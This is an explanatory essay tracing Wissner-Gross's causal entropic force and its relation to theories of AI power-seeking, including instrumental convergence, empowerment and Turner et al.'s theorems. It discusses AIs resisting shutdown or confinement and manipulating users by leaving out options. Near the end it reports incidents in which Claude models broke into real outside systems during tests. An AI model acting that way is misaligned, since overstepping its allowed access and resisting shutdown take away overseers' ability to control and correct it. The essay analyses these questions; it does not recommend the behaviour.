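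A more recent simulation produced long chains of agents without any planning, so such patterns are poor evidence of intelligence. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) placed agents at random on a square grid and let them wander into empty neighboring squares without looking ahead. Their only other rule was to stop for as long as they touched at least two others. They still gathered into long chains. When agents stay where they were first placed, an unbroken cluster reaches from one side of the grid to the other once they fill about 59% of the squares. With the wandering agents, this took only 46%.

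### Entropica and Physical Superintelligence

The company behind the video was exploring uses of the theory in robotics, economics and defense when Inside Science wrote about it in April 2013. A month later, Ball predicted that Entropica would "stand or fall on its ability to address real problems". The company produced none of the later models of collective behavior.

Wissner-Gross has since helped found another company, Physical Superintelligence. He sits on its board and has a financial interest in it. In *Physical Superintelligence*, his announcement of the company, he describes a team of nearly 20 people building an AI system to discover new physics by reasoning like a theorist and running tests like an experimentalist. He mentions neither Entropica nor the equation.

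Physical Superintelligence's results will therefore neither support nor undermine F = T ∇ Sτ, unless path entropy turns out to guide the company's system. A search for new physics might well benefit from keeping several approaches open but, as in Go, only because one of them may succeed. Wissner-Gross presented Entropica as an AI that needed no goal, whereas he announced Physical Superintelligence with the single mission of "new physics, at scale".

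## Freedom of action and AI power-seeking, 2013 to 2026

The talk contained only a few sentences on "cybernetic revolt", but Wissner-Gross had said more about the dangers of AI in his April 2013 interview with io9. He thought the urge for control might come before intelligence, so he predicted that AI systems "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning that they would by nature resist confinement. He said that general intelligence could even be defined as the effect of a process that tries to stay out of a box. He also thought that a program able to rewrite itself could conceivably become better and better at maximizing its own future possibilities.

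When asked whether such a machine would be friendly, Wissner-Gross replied, "we don't yet have a universal answer to that." His closest example was automated trading, where programs compete for scarce resources and, at the highest speeds, respond little to the slower human economy. He added that competition was not inevitable, since the two disks in the string-pulling simulation had cooperated. They had no conflicting goals, however.

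### Power as a means and power as a drive

By 2013, AI researchers already had an explanation of why machines might seek control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates, in works from 2008 and 2012. Their thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Bostrom counts a means as convergent if it raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates include survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping options open.

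Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can't make any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would also make fewer if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect its goal. The second reason casts doubt on what Wissner-Gross said about self-rewriting programs. A paperclip machine that turned itself into a maximizer of future possibilities could expect fewer paperclips, so it should leave its goal alone and seek options only as far as they help it make paperclips.

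In instrumental convergence, an agent starts with a final goal and seeks power as a means to it. For Wissner-Gross, the basic drive is to widen one's options, and his talk compares goals to tunnels, worth entering only for what lies beyond them. Both kinds of agent would gather resources, so they might look the same until there is something to spend the resources on. A machine whose final goal is to deliver one letter has no use for its options after the delivery and could let anybody switch it off, while a machine that maximizes path entropy always has a use for its options.

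Omohundro and Bostrom ask what an agent that can already plan would do, whereas Wissner-Gross wanted to explain where the ability to plan comes from. His explanation could be wrong even if capable machines do tend to seek power.

### Who connected the two ideas

Readers noticed the resemblance almost at once. In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter wrote that the paper was really about having more choices and that "a better word would be power". Another disagreed, arguing that evolved creatures will destroy resources that only their rivals can use, if doing so takes little effort, and that this fits entropy better than power. The second commenter seems to confuse path entropy with ordinary entropy. Burning a rival's food store produces ordinary entropy, but it may well leave fewer paths open.

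A third commenter, who belonged to a research group working with Daniel Polani, complained that the idea wasn't new. Polani had long studied an "essentially identical concept" called empowerment, the commenter wrote, and it was understandable, "if not totally acceptable", that outsiders didn't know the earlier work. Empowerment, which dates from a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what the agent senses a set number of steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, so empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different results.

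The complaint is fair about the general idea, but "identical" is too strong. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, which is close to counting its possible futures. When chance plays a part, the two measures can give completely different results.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin cites Wissner-Gross and Freer and connects their force with Omohundro's theory. He recalls a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello, a board game in which a player may have many legal moves or very few. The program scored each position by adding up several weighted features and learned the weights. It improved greatly when he added one more feature, the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and people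 playing against it often had only one or two legal moves.

Hibbard expected advanced AI to behave the same way, widening its own options and narrowing those of its competitors. For example, a system that millions of people rely on for information could steer them away from certain choices by not mentioning those choices. The minus sign in his feature is an important change from Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, where path entropy covers every moving part of the scene, so an opponent's possible moves would add to the total. Hibbard also rejected the word "drive". In his account, an agent has no goals except those in its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, and it seeks more options only when doing so raises the expected score.

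The best-known mathematical treatment of AI power-seeking, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), doesn't cite Wissner-Gross or Freer. It proves that under certain conditions most goals make it optimal to keep "a range of options available", which sounds very much like the talk. It cites Omohundro and Bostrom for the idea of power-seeking and Polani's group for empowerment, which it discusses in an appendix. Tarsney calls it the closest precedent for his own work. The theory of AI power-seeking seems to have developed without F = T ∇ Sτ, despite the similarity.

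### Three measures of the same choice

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a number that says how good it is. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

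V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it acted as well as possible, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite even for a very patient agent.

Suppose an agent can choose among three end states and will stay in the chosen one for good. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the expected value of the largest of three random numbers, which is 3/4. If chance picks the end state instead, the expected reward is 1/2. The table also includes a case in between, where the agent's choice takes effect half the time and chance picks otherwise. The table's path entropy values are calculated with the three end states equally likely in every case.

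| What settles the end state | Path entropy | Empowerment | Expected reward (POWER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |
| Choice half the time, chance otherwise | 1.58 bits | 0.33 bits | 5/8 |
| Chance alone | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 |

Path entropy is the same in every row because it measures only how varied the futures are, regardless of what decides between them. Taken literally, the equation gives an agent as much reason to seek a place where a roulette wheel decides its future as a place where the agent decides.

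Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations largely avoid this problem, because the random kicks act only on the parts that the force can push. Canessa described the kicks as "internal Gaussian forces". They stand in for the actions an agent might take, so their variety roughly represents the variety of its choices. This no longer works when the surroundings are also random, as with weather or other people. Kappen raised a separate objection, that the exact path entropy in the simulations may not vary at all.

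Turner and colleagues also criticized empowerment. Like path entropy, it needs an arbitrary time horizon, and in one of their examples its value depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, no matter how large that number is. They thought a modified version might solve this.

### What the theorems prove, and the doubts about them

Turner and colleagues argue mainly by counting. An agent might face a fork where the left branch leads only to shutdown and the right branch leads to a choice of three other end states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. An agent that cares only about where it ends up should therefore go right in three quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are. The theorems extend this to much larger environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make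 it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

Even so, the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one action takes the agent to a place where it can reach three end states, and a second action takes it to a place where it can reach only two of them. The first place has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second action is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because going through the first place is a detour unless the third end state is the best. A path-entropy maximizer with a long enough horizon would always take the detour, while an agent with a final goal usually wouldn't.

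Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but stressed that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover only agents that act perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later covered a wider range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn from experience.

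The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems reveal much about danger. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what it would have done if they had been shuffled. At the fork, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 orders. An engineer who deliberately gives shutdown the highest reward will get one of those six, and the other 18 don't affect how that agent behaves. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers try to choose good rewards, but thought it might still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The dispute is therefore largely about how precisely training can set a machine's goals, which a theorem about random goals can't settle.

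Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that it is the best destination for most reward functions. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would realize that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

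Dreamland should work on Wissner-Gross's agent, though, because the agent only maximizes path entropy. In a network of 1,000 states, each connected to all the others, every step adds almost 10 bits of it. This undermines his claim that AI would by nature resist confinement. A machine that maximized path entropy would stay in its box if it calculated that more paths were possible inside than outside.

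Thorstad's other main objection is that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI might disempower humanity, people would have to show that it would want power enough to override everything else it valued.

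Tarsney is more sympathetic. He concludes that power is useful for most final goals, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. For instance, a pilot's license and a medical license open different careers, and nobody can say which gives a person more power without knowing something about what that person wants. The usefulness of power predicts behavior better when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. If one option puts every possible outcome within reach, no final goal gives the agent a reason to prefer a narrower choice.

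### Control and intelligence in current systems

An example from Turner and colleagues, who were not writing about Wissner-Gross, illustrates a difficulty with the idea that the urge for control comes before intelligence. An agent could reach five end states but doesn't know how. If the rewards are random as before, it can expect a reward of 1/2 while it chooses blindly, 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five. Only the agent's knowledge has changed, so here the control comes from the intelligence. Wissner-Gross could reply that he was talking about the urge to control, which might make an agent learn in the first place.

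Researchers have begun to measure how much control language models have when they work as agents, taking actions such as clicking on a web page. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate this from text records of what an agent did and what followed. The original measure uses the best possible way of acting, but this one uses the agent's actual behavior, which depends on its instructions and memory as well as the underlying model. The reasoning is that an agent with more influence over what happens next should do better on average if the rewards could be anywhere, as the three end states show. The measure captures how much an agent influences events, so a model could score highly without any desire for influence.

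Evidence about models' motives has to come from what they do when control would help them. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

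In these cases, the models overreached while trying to complete tasks that people had set. That fits seeking power as a means to a goal better than it fits a basic drive to widen options, but it is only modest evidence for instrumental convergence because breaking into systems was close to what the tests asked for. The incidents also seem to have been rare. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others. Claude probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of those transcripts, so the numbers don't show how often a model would overreach if it could.

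Developers train language models mainly to predict text and then to do well on tasks. They did not have to give the models an urge to control the future to make them capable. This counts against a general rule that the urge for control comes first and intelligence emerges from it, as Wissner-Gross proposed, unless training produces such an urge without anyone noticing. Some other kind of machine might still become intelligent by seeking control.

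### Wissner-Gross's later views

Wissner-Gross was more optimistic about friendliness in *Engines Of Freedom*, a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He wrote that machines seeking freedom should have "great empathy for humans", because they would need our help with some of their goals, and that destructive behavior would be "highly unintelligent", because it is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. The argument has some merit. Thorstad mentions a similar one by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that a machine that disempowered humanity might lose options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

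But whether destroying something reduces a machine's options depends on what it destroys. The Othello program benefited from leaving its opponents almost no moves. A person about to switch a machine off threatens nearly all of its options, so a machine that cared only about its own freedom might consider it well worth stopping that person, even by irreversible means. Wissner-Gross also suggested that even a selfish machine would treat people well, because doing so would make it more likely that it lives in a universe where still higher intelligences treat it well. This argument holds only if the machine takes its own conduct as evidence of how other minds behave, which it might not do.

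Wissner-Gross's better proposal was to build machines that maximize humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. Polani and Christoph Salge made a similar suggestion in 2017, and Turner and colleagues cite their work among studies in which agents that maximized people's empowerment behaved helpfully. But people often want to give up options, for example by having a child or taking a vow, and a machine built to maximize their freedom might try to talk them out of it.

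In the essay, Wissner-Gross also drew practical lessons from finance. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading in a crisis, and he thought these might develop into a central power to cut AI systems off from the outside world. Rules that make large traders report to regulators might become a requirement to license and register advanced AI. He proposed progressive "intelligence taxes" to narrow the gap between people and machines. He had told io9 that intelligent machines would by nature resist confinement, but he did not explain how the cut-off would work on them.

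In 2026, Wissner-Gross's website listed the essay among his publications but listed no later publications on causal entropic forces. The site described him as a co-host of the podcast Moonshots and the writer of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, but gave no position on the risks of AI.
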